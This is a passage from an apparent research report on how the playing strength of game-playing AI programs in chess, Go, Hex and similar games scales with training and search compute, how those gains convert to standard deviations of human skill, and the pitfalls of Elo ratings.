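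In Connect Four, strength grew as the 0.88 power of network size after 10,000 training steps, when more training hardly helped. Dividing the exponent for compute, 0.55, by 0.88 gives an exponent of about 0.62 for the best network size at a given budget, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. By that rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for their training budgets. The rule may not transfer, because it comes from much simpler games and a different type of network. If it does, DeepMind's training curves stayed flat for so long partly because small networks were trained for too long, and a better use of the same compute would have given a larger gain per tenfold increase near the end.

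The frontiers for Connect Four and Pentago both stay straight until they approach perfect play, then plateau. Connect Four has a solver, a program that works out the best move in any position, and the agents on the plateau were within ten points of it. The weakest agent was almost 1,200 points lower. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros built a near-perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times the search and a database of perfect opening play. Without a perfect or near-perfect player for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether agents had plateaued because they had reached the top of the game or because training had failed.

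A power law in strength also produces uneven progress against a fixed opponent. With Jones's slope, an agent that starts level with its opponent scores 95% after one OOM of extra compute and 99.7% after two. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that strength can grow without limit in a game without draws, while the share of games won cannot. They note that chess engines could keep improving for many OOMs, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion.

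Researchers have since applied the log-linear form to tasks without an opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses two agents' results on the same task to simulate matches between them, computes Elo ratings from those matches, and fits a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of training compute.

### When a larger network plays worse

In the 2022 experiments, ratings in Oware, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. A large network can represent any strategy that a small one can, so its training must have gone wrong. Neumann and Gros first suspected the way they had encoded the board, but in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) they found the same reversal in checkers and proposed another cause.

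Their explanation is based on how often each position comes up. If we rank positions by frequency, the nth most common one appears about 1/n^a times as often as the first, with a between 0.8 and 1.0. This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words appear in a text. The agents learned the common positions best, and larger networks predicted the results of Connect Four positions more accurately than smaller ones. In Connect Four and Pentago, the common positions come early in the game, where good judgement matters most.

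In Oware and checkers, pieces leave the board as the game goes on, so different games converge on a small set of endings, and many of the most frequent positions come late in the game. In Oware, no late positions appear at the very top of the frequency ranking, but they make up more than 80% of positions beyond a certain rank. The larger networks predicted these endings better than the smaller ones did, but predicted openings worse. The largest network first learned the openings, then partly forgot them as training continued. The loss on openings mattered more than the gain on endings, because search alone can handle most endings.

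Neumann and Gros ruled out perfect play as the cause of the reversal, because Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings. Their own explanation is less certain, because the pattern is weaker in checkers and removing late positions from the Oware training data did not fix the problem.

A compute frontier includes only the best agent at each budget, so large networks that fail in this way don't appear in it. Their failure still lowers the slope, as in the 148 points per tenfold increase in compute for Oware. That slope describes one training method applied to one game, and a better method might give a higher one.

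### Exchanging training for search

Jones had every agent search 64 positions per move, both in training and in the rating games. He then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move for agents trained on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about fifteen.

An agent that searches 64 positions per move could play equally well while searching about 4 if it had ten times the training. With about 34 times the training, it could do without search altogether, and training beyond that could not reduce search any further. If ten times the training adds 500 points, and fifteen times the search (1.18 orders of magnitude) adds the same, then ten times the inference compute spent on search adds about 425.

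Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He suggests the difference is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. Because search uses compute again at every move, more training makes sense for an agent that will play many games.

More search can make up for less training only over a limited range. Each agent's rating levels off as its search grows, so an undertrained agent can't reach perfect play through search alone.

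The training slopes also include the effect of extra inference compute. Jones held the number of positions searched constant, as did Neumann and Gros, but a larger network needs more operations to evaluate each position. In Connect Four, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a network four times as large, which uses four times as much inference compute per move, so the 220-point gain comes from both increases.

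Neumann and Gros also tested fully trained Connect Four agents, giving each the same number of operations per move, so small networks could search up to a hundred times as many positions as the largest ones. Strength grew more slowly with network size than before, and the largest networks fell below the trend.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran the engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion evaluated moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They trained three transformers to predict the evaluations. To play, a network evaluates each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

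*CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess transformers that follow instructions about playing style, later rated the same three networks against Stockfish set to a nominal strength of 2000.

| Parameters | Tournament among programs | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against people | Rating in *CHSM8* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 2054 | | 2403 |
| 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | | 2584 |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 2505 |

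The three networks trained for the same number of steps, so training compute was roughly proportional to size and grew by about 1.48 OOMs from the smallest to the largest. Tournament ratings rose by 274 points, or 185 per OOM, and ratings against bots rose by 166 per OOM. In *CHSM8* the gain was only 102 points, or 69 per OOM, and the middle network was rated above the largest. The level of the *CHSM8* ratings is uncertain, because *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that the strength of Stockfish's weakened settings varies with hardware, version and time limit.

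These slopes probably understate how much skill well-used compute would add. Ruoss and colleagues enlarged the network but not the data, and in their smaller experiments, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) shows the same limit in a plain transformer. When trained on 10,000 games, it chose the best move no more often with sixteen layers than with two. A network that also learned to predict future moves kept improving up to sixteen layers, so the limit depends on the method as well as the data.

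The networks were also trained to imitate Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network is unlikely to play much better than the engine it imitates. Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711 in their tournament, about 400 points above the largest network. This ceiling flattens a curve of skill against compute as perfect play would, but at a much lower level of skill.

The largest network's two Lichess ratings differ by 596 points. At 185 points per OOM, that is as much as three OOMs of training compute would add. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

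- People resign when they are clearly lost, but bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more often than people do.

They did not test which of these matters most. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 beside ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Those two ratings come from games between computers, so they can't be compared directly with the 2895.

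Later work has improved these networks mainly through better design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela team, adapts the transformer to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted networks outperform theirs at similar size with fewer operations. Counting training operations would miss this gain in effective compute.

### Elo per doubling of search

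Tests of chess engines often state the gain per doubling of thinking time or of positions searched. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so a gain of 50 points per doubling is 166 points per OOM. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, ran early experiments by matching copies of the machine that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Results at fixed depth must first be converted to positions searched, because looking one move deeper multiplies the number of positions by a factor that depends on the program.

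In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network on eight GPUs in two and a half days, at a rental cost of $43.20. He then varied only the network's search, over a wide range, in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed numbers of positions. The ratings below come from the closest match at each search setting.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from ten times the search | Gain per doubling | Drawn games |
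|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | | | 24% |
| 100 | 2,456 | | | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 | 56% |

The gain shrank by more than two thirds between the first tenfold increase and the last, while the share of draws tripled. Draws narrow rating gaps because Elo depends on the average score. Suppose the stronger program wins three games for every one it loses. With no draws, it scores 75%, a lead of 191 points. If half the games are drawn, it scores 62.5% and leads by 89 points. If 80% are drawn, it leads by 35. In Braun's matches, the network scored 65% twice, first with 51 wins and 21 losses, and again with 45 wins and 15 losses. The Elo formula gives a lead of 108 points in both cases, although the ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.4 to 3.

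Draws don't account for all of the decline, however. Applying the Elo formula to Braun's match scores gives the ratings of the Stockfish opponents as well:

| Positions searched by Stockfish 13 | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,700 | |
| 10,000 | 2,470 | 232 |
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 190 |
| 200,000 | 3,230 | 130 |

At around 3,100 points, Stockfish still gained 130 points from a doubling of compute, or 430 per tenfold increase. Braun's network gained 137 from a tenfold increase at the same level. Both ratings come from the same scale, so the network must have had limits of its own. One may be how it searched. At the larger settings it examined 4 or 16 lines of play at once to save time, which makes the search choose its lines less well.

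Braun also trained a smaller version of the network, with about a thirteenth as many parameters. It gained 176 points between 10,000 and 100,000 searches, more than the original did over the same range. But at 100,000 searches it was rated 2,873, below the original at 1,000 searches, despite using roughly seven times as many operations per move. Search at that level was a poor substitute for a better network, whereas Jones found a nearly even exchange between the two in Hex.

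Other chess programs gain at rates within the range in Braun's table. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, searching with 400 simulations per move added 566 points to Leela's network and 693 to AlphaZero's, compared with playing the network's preferred move. If that move takes one evaluation and the search takes 400, the gains are about 220 and 270 points per OOM. *CHSM8* reports that ChessLFM gains about 310 points when it takes about 30 times as long per move, which is about 210 points per OOM. KataGo's developers estimate 500 to 830 points per OOM for Go, where draws are rare.

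Among the strongest engines, even large efforts add few points. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that 14 months of continuous development, from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, added about 46 points. Replacing Leela's older network with a transformer of the same size added over 100.

### Converting the slopes into standard deviations

Jones's experiments and those of Neumann and Gros are the cleanest measurements of the return to compute, but neither gives a rate in SDs of human skill. Nobody has a large list of rated human players for 9×9 Hex or Pentago, so there is no human SD to divide by. Using the SD from chess would assume that an Elo point means as much in one game as in another, but on a 3×3 Hex board, all ratings from random to perfect play fall within 240 points, which is less than one SD of chess ratings.

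Hex also shows how the rate in SDs per OOM could change with the difficulty of a task. Suppose, for illustration, that random and perfect play were six SDs apart on every board. Going from random to perfect play takes about 1.5 OOMs of compute on a 5×5 board and 3.6 on a 9×9 board, so the rate would be 3.9 SDs per OOM on the smaller board and 1.6 on the larger one. The slope in Elo is the same on both boards. If harder games spread people over more Elo points, the same slope in Elo gives fewer SDs per OOM.

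For chess, the spread of human skill can be estimated from Lichess ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives a mean rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. In a normal distribution, the bottom 5% are more than 1.64 standard deviations (SDs) below the mean and the top 10% are more than 1.28 SDs above it, so one SD is about 320 points by the first figure and 370 by the second. The centre of the distribution seems to have stayed about the same, since *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 is higher than those of 51% of players.

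| What changed | Elo points per OOM | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Network size without search, tournament of Ruoss and colleagues | 185 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| The same networks, ratings in *CHSM8* | 69 | 0.2 |
| Braun's network, 100 to 1,000 searches | 469 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Braun's network, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 0.4 |
| Stockfish 13, 10,000 to 100,000 positions | 630 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

Only the first two rows concern training compute. Their gains are smaller than the roughly 1 SD per OOM that Greenblatt suggests for training without search, but the fixed data and the teacher's limited strength both reduce them. The result also depends on the choice of population, since 185 points is 0.5 SDs on the 2019 FIDE list and 0.8 SDs on the 2025 list.

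Even in chess, converting the gains in the table to SDs assumes that a point gained against programs equals a point gained against people, because all the gains come from games between programs. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network against people, so their data don't show how ratings against people rise with compute. That network's rating of 2895 is about 3.7 SDs above the Lichess mean if one SD is 370 points. If the tournament's rating gaps between networks were the same against people, the smallest network would be about 3.0 SDs above the mean, and the range measured would lie near the top of the human range. But the largest network's ratings against people and against bots differ by 596 points, or 1.6 to 1.9 SDs, which is about three times the gain from an OOM of training compute.

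## How long programs took to cross the human range

Most of the agents in these experiments never played people, but chess and Go programs have met human opponents for decades. Their history covers every level of skill from beginner to better than the best human players. People also cite this history as evidence when they disagree about how quickly AI will pass through the human range in other fields.

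### Five crossings and their dates

The research group AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to cross the human range on several tasks. It counts from when a program first performs as well as a human beginner to when a program matches the best people, or the best people the group could find data for.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
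| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess crossing ends in the first year when a program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated higher than any person had ever been. That program, Rybka 1.2, was rated 2902, and the human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning a match doesn't prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* says chess programs became superhuman in 1997, which shortens the crossing to 40 years. Using Rybka's rating has a weakness too, because the Swedish association rates programs by their games against one another, so 2902 and 2851 come from different pools of players.

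The start date is even less well supported. It comes from a chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* that shows a program at around 800 in 1957 and gives no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date partly because it wanted to err toward making the human range look narrower. It warns that none of its sources for the earliest programs seems very reliable.

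For Go, Grace relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. Fotland calls the early data poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The end date is firmer because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version from October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. By the Elo formula, the October version was stronger than Ke if the May version would have scored more than 11% against him.

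AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* measures the crossing from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 to Chinook's match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of illness after six draws. It infers the strength of Samuel's program partly from a reported rise in IBM's share price. AI Impacts found discrepancies in the accounts it used and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

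Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. His end date is AlphaStar's win over MaNa, a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the crossing ends below the level of the best human. The start date is also for the original StarCraft, while the end date is for StarCraft II. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more precisely than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agrees. A stricter limit on the program's speed would move the end date.

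Of these cases, image classification has the least human data. Programs had to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses as its "beginner" the median of five of Korzekwa's colleagues and friends, who got 19% of the images wrong, and as its "expert" one trained annotator, who got 5.1% wrong. A network called AlexNet passed the beginner level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the expert in 2015 with 4.5%. The crossing began with a jump, since every entrant in the previous two annual contests had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

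### The dispute over the width of the human range

AI Impacts gathered these cases because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argued that all humans sit close together on the scale of intelligence, far above a mouse, whereas people tend to picture a long distance between an ordinary person and Einstein. Human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals, so going from poor human performance to excellent should take little extra engineering. An AI system could then spend decades below the human range and pass through it almost at once.

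The slow crossings seem to refute the idea that the human range is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that people differ enormously at tasks that matter to them. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. People with similar bodies can also perform very differently, since the fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

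People who think the human range is narrow can reply that board games are a special case. Human brains didn't evolve to play chess, so people play it with abilities that serve other purposes, and beginners use those abilities badly. Beginners may therefore play nearly as badly as possible, and the human range would fill almost the whole scale. At tasks that brains evolved to do, even an untrained person would be far up the scale, and the human range would be narrow.

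The five cases give this reply some support. The first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, and programs then took 49 years to cross the human range. StarCraft programs could also beat a beginner from the start. In image classification, by contrast, programs took at least 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to match the trained annotator. Brains evolved to recognise objects, which fits the reply, but this is a single case with six human subjects. Driving fits less well, because it depends on seeing and steering, yet driving software still spent years between the worst human drivers and the best.

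A program may also cross the human range slowly because its abilities are uneven. Chess computers calculated far better than any grandmaster while they still misjudged certain positions. An average of very high and very low abilities can stay inside the human range for a long time even if each ability crosses it quickly. Another possible explanation is that the gap between humans and other animals is so large that even the differences between people, a small fraction of that gap, are large. If so, crossing the range takes a long time, but adding compute should keep producing large gains above the best human.

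AI Impacts concludes that neither the similarity of human brains nor the spread of human performance is enough to determine how much engineering or compute it should take to cross the human range. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on a healthy brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, regardless of how hard the machine was to design.

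### From years to compute

Years are a poor unit for the question of this report, because a year can bring very different amounts of compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs from 1990 onwards. They measured chess compute in positions searched per second, and it grew by 38% a year on average, or 0.14 OOMs. Go compute grew by 95% a year, or 0.29 OOMs. (Some of the total growth factors in their paper contradict each other, so the calculations here use the annual rates.)

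At 0.14 OOMs a year, the 49 years of the chess crossing brought 6.9 OOMs of hardware. The rating rose from 800 to 2902, a gain of 2,102 points, so

2,102 / 6.9 ≈ 306 Elo points per OOM

Dividing the rating points gained per OOM by the standard deviation of ratings on the FIDE lists gives 0.9 SDs per OOM with the 2019 list and 1.4 with the 2025 list. Measured by percentile instead, the best of the 350,000 players on the 2019 list is about 4.5 SDs above the mean. If programs gained points evenly, they took 4.0 OOMs to climb from that list's mean of 1670 to Rybka's 2902, or 1.1 SDs per OOM.

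The first of these results depends on the doubtful rating from 1957. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) rates an early version of MacHack, a mid-1960s program, at about 1500 and describes the rise from there to 2011 as strikingly linear. Starting from MacHack in 1965 gives a gain of 1,402 points over 5.7 OOMs, or about 244 per OOM.

On these dates the Go crossing was at most 19 years shorter than the chess crossing, and it took more compute. Thirty years at 0.29 OOMs a year is 8.7 OOMs. In a field of 100,000 to a million players, the best is 4.3 to 4.8 SDs above the median, so a program that started at the median gained about 0.5 SDs per OOM. If it started two SDs below the median, as a true beginner might, it gained 0.7 to 0.8 SDs per OOM. These rates are far below the 4 SDs per OOM from AlphaGo Zero's training curve, but the OOMs here measure a different quantity,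 the hardware that programs used while playing.

### How much of the gain came from hardware

Dividing the whole gain by the growth in hardware overstates the return to compute, because programmers also improved their software over those decades. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to separate the two effects. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she looked for estimates of how much a doubling of hardware adds and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Chess programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades, and her estimates, which she calls very noisy, were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain.

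Thompson and colleagues divide the gains between compute and other causes very differently. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 chess programs against the logarithm of compute and found that ratings rose 242 points per tenfold increase in compute. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute only the remaining 12% to other causes such as better algorithms. For 104 Go programs, the rise was 246 points per tenfold increase, and compute accounted for 49% of the variation.

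Later chess programs had both faster machines and better algorithms, so in a fit that includes only compute, the estimated effect of compute also includes the effect of any software progress that kept pace with it. The 88% therefore doesn't settle how much hardware contributed. Thompson and colleagues say in their conclusion that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. They rely on engineers' experiments, not the fit, to argue that compute causes better performance. They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

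A cleaner method is to keep the software fixed and change only the hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* does this with Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home computer became about eight times as fast at running the program. The post reports that eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points, or 209 per OOM. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, so eight years of better software was equivalent to 1.5 OOMs of compute.

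The post concludes that compute explains 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess. The upper figure comes from dividing the 189 points gained from hardware by 379, the gap between the two versions on a public rating list. But all programs on that list run on the same type of processor, so the 379 points measure software alone. A player who upgraded both the computer and the program would have gained roughly 189 plus 379 points, if the gains add, and a third of that total would have come from hardware. Dividing the combined gain by the growth in hardware gives about 630 points per OOM, three times the return to compute alone.

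Other measurements with fixed software vary:

| Evidence | Elo points per OOM | SDs per OOM, FIDE 2019 | SDs per OOM, FIDE 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches between versions of Belle, 1970s | 257 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Swedish list's change of hardware, 2008 | about 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute | 209 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Stockfish's formula for gains from speed | 329 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

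The figure for Belle combines two estimates from Grace's report. Each extra move of search depth added about 200 points, and searching one move deeper took six times the speed. The figure applies between 1,400 and 2,000 points, and the gains were smaller above that. For 2008, the Swedish association's testers doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Grace attributes around 30 of those points to the 64-bit system, which leaves about 90 for the eightfold increase in hardware.

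The last row uses a constant from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which multiplying speed by e (about 2.72) adds 143 points, or 329 points per tenfold increase. This figure may be too high for comparison with people. In the benchmarking post, the gap between the two Stockfish versions was 631 points when they played each other but 379 on the list that includes many programs. If the formula is inflated by the same ratio, 329 becomes about 200. The team that built Deep Blue also assumed 200 points per tenfold increase when planning its hardware.

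At 200 points per OOM, hardware growth of 0.14 OOMs a year adds 28 points a year. That is 56% of the 50 points a year in Grace's data and 74% of the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found over their longer period. Much of the disagreement about hardware's share therefore comes from different estimates of how fast programs improved overall.

Gains from hardware and software are also hard to separate. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests that programmers may write for the computers of their day, in which case a new program's advantage over an old one would depend on the computer used for the test. It proposes testing this with matches between old and new programs at several levels of compute. It also notes that some of the knowledge built into chess programs came from work on large computers, so part of the apparent improvement in software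 came from earlier compute.

Greenblatt's estimate is 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, which counts software improvements as well as hardware. The comparable figure from chess history is the gain from more hardware with software fixed, which is 200 points per OOM, or 0.6 to 0.9 SDs. The total gain per OOM of hardware, 0.9 to 1.4 SDs, looks closer to his estimate only because it includes gains from better software but divides by the growth in hardware alone. Even the comparable figure mainly measures inference compute, because chess programs of that era relied on search during play and had little or no training.

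### What calendar time hides

Developers can also reach a crossing earlier by suddenly spending more. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second on a supercomputer. Thompson and colleagues also cite a later test indicating that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. Home computers were therefore powerful enough before the match, but the necessary software didn't exist yet, so IBM made up for it by spending more on hardware.

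Spending on Go hardware peaked in 2008, when the creators of the program MoGo used supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. According to Grace, individuals, pairs and university groups developed most Go programs between those peaks. Programs had improved by about one stone (one step on the amateur ranking scale) a year for three decades before DeepMind ran AlphaGo Fan on 176 GPUs in 2015.

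A GPU of that time could perform roughly 5 trillion operations a second, and a desktop processor perhaps 300 billion. AlphaGo Fan therefore had about 3.5 OOMs more compute than a program on a desktop computer, equal to 12 years of growth at the average rate for Go. In years, its rise to professional level looks like a break with the past. To see whether it was also unusual for its compute, we can use the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to Go programs:

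rating = 1,501 + 246 · log10(compute in billions of operations per second)

For 176 GPUs, the formula gives a rating of about 2,960. AlphaGo Fan's rating was 3,144, about 180 points higher. Go programs typically fall about 400 points above or below the line, so AlphaGo Fan's strength was ordinary for its hardware. The test is lenient, because the fit probably includes the AlphaGo programs and combines ratings from different sources, but the result is consistent with the idea that DeepMind's spending produced a decade of progress in a year or two.

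The line also predicts the next two years badly. The final AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs, a twelfth as many as AlphaGo Lee, so the line predicts a fall of 265 points, but the rating rose by 1,446. Part of the reason is that compute in this dataset means the speed of the hardware during play, and by 2017 DeepMind was putting much of its compute into training. The new network design may account for most of the rise. Over the two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose 2,041 points, as much as Go programs had gained in 24 years at their average pace of 84 points a year.

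## When a higher rating does not mean proportionally more skill

DeepMind's Go programs gained those 2,041 points in two years, but DeepMind reported no games between people and the strongest program, AlphaGo Zero. Its lead over the best humans is inferred from games between programs, which assumes that a rating gain against programs reflects an equal gain against people. Forecasters who extend the trend also assume that a 500-point gap represents the same difference in skill anywhere on the scale. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

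### Few games connect programs to people

The post *truth from zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans. By the Elo formula, the best human would then win about one game in 5,600. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins against top professionals show, at 95% confidence, a lead of at least 520 points, but they set no upper limit on it. Demonstrating a lead of 1,500 points at the same confidence would take about 17,000 straight wins. Ratings that high therefore come from a chain of programs, each rated by its games against the next.

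Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe such a chain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They wanted to place KataGo, playing without search, on a scale of professional players' ratings:

1. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, and so put it 400 points above that player's 3,845. They concede that a 20–0 record guarantees a win rate of only 83%, a lead of about 280 points.
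2. They added 150 points for a later version of ELF and treated an early KataGo network as its equal.
3. They subtracted 834 points for searching 1,600 positions per move instead of 80,000, by extending a curve fitted to games among KataGo networks.
4. They subtracted another 823 because KataGo without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against that early network.

The result is about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. KataGo bots without search rank among Europe's top 100 players on the Go server KGS, which is roughly consistent with that result. But people play less seriously online, and they can play a bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

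Chains like this can overstate gains in skill because a program may learn to beat its relatives in ways that don't work on other opponents. Suppose version 2 of a program scores 90% against version 1, a lead of 382 points. In three games out of four, it wins by steering into a kind of position that version 1 always misplays. In the remaining quarter, it scores 60%, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90 overall. People don't share version 1's blind spot, so against a person as strong as version 1, version 2 scores only 60%, a lead of 70 points. If the upgrade took ten times the compute, and one SD is the German chess federation's 369 points, the gain is 1.0 SD per OOM when measured in games between the programs and 0.2 when measured in games against people.

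The distortion is smaller in real cases. The rating gaps between KataGo's 2019 networks, and between the two versions of Stockfish, were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large when the programs played related programs as in ratings that included unrelated ones. Neither case involves people, and the error can also go the other way. The largest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating 596 points higher against people than against bots.

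A stretch of that size would lower Greenblatt's Go estimate only a little, because Greenblatt converted ranks, not points, into SDs. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's 1,600-point gain between hours 15 and 40 were worth only 1,000 points against people. Its wins over AlphaGo Lee fix the upper end near 4,000, so its rating at hour 15 would be about 3,000 instead of 2,400. Wang and colleagues put a rating of 3,063 within the world's top 500, on a scale they think is broadly similar to DeepMind's. Starting from the 500th-best player instead of the 1000th lowers the estimate from 3.9–4.6 SDs per OOM to 3.4–4.0.

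The top human level also changes. AI Impacts notes that the record human chess rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

### Players who beat each other in a circle

A relation is non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts an even score for every pairing, although every result is certain.

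Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for Elo to work. Write p(A,B) for the probability that A beats B. Ratings can reproduce a set of results only if, for every three players,

log[p(A,B)/p(B,A)] + log[p(B,C)/p(C,B)] + log[p(C,A)/p(A,C)] = 0

In rock-paper-scissors, every term is large and positive, so the sum can't be zero.

They also examined a circle among real Go programs. It contained a version of AlphaGo that used a value network, another that used a policy network, and an older program called Zen.

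| Match | Score Elo predicts for the first program | Actual score | Prediction of the extended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 41% | 70% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 42% | 60% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The extended system, which Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo, gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, x and y, that describe its style. The natural logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j is then

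r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j)

The style terms can favour each player in turn around a circle, which a single rating cannot do.

Circles also allow a rating to change without any change in skill. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. Adding an exact copy of C to the pool raises B's rating, because B now has two opponents it usually beats, and lowers A's, because A now has two it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, the Elo formula puts B about 180 points above A, although A still beats B 99% of the time. Developers run the same risk when they rate a new program mainly against its own earlier versions, because this fills the pool with near-copies.

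Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to remove the effect. It rates each player against the mixture of players that is hardest to beat. Copies of a player share a single weight in this mixture, so adding more copies does not change the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when far more data exist. It also argues that copies can still distort multidimensional Elo.

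How much this matters near the top of the human range depends on where the circles occur. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most occur at middling skill. It describes the games people play as shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in circles. Near the bottom, few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. In the middle, many strategies of similar strength counter one another. At the top, near perfect play, few strategies remain, and the stronger player usually wins.

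Go provably contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players use their early stones to signal which strategy each is following, look up which of them is supposed to win, and then play to produce that result. No person would play like that, so the proof is weak evidence about ordinary games.

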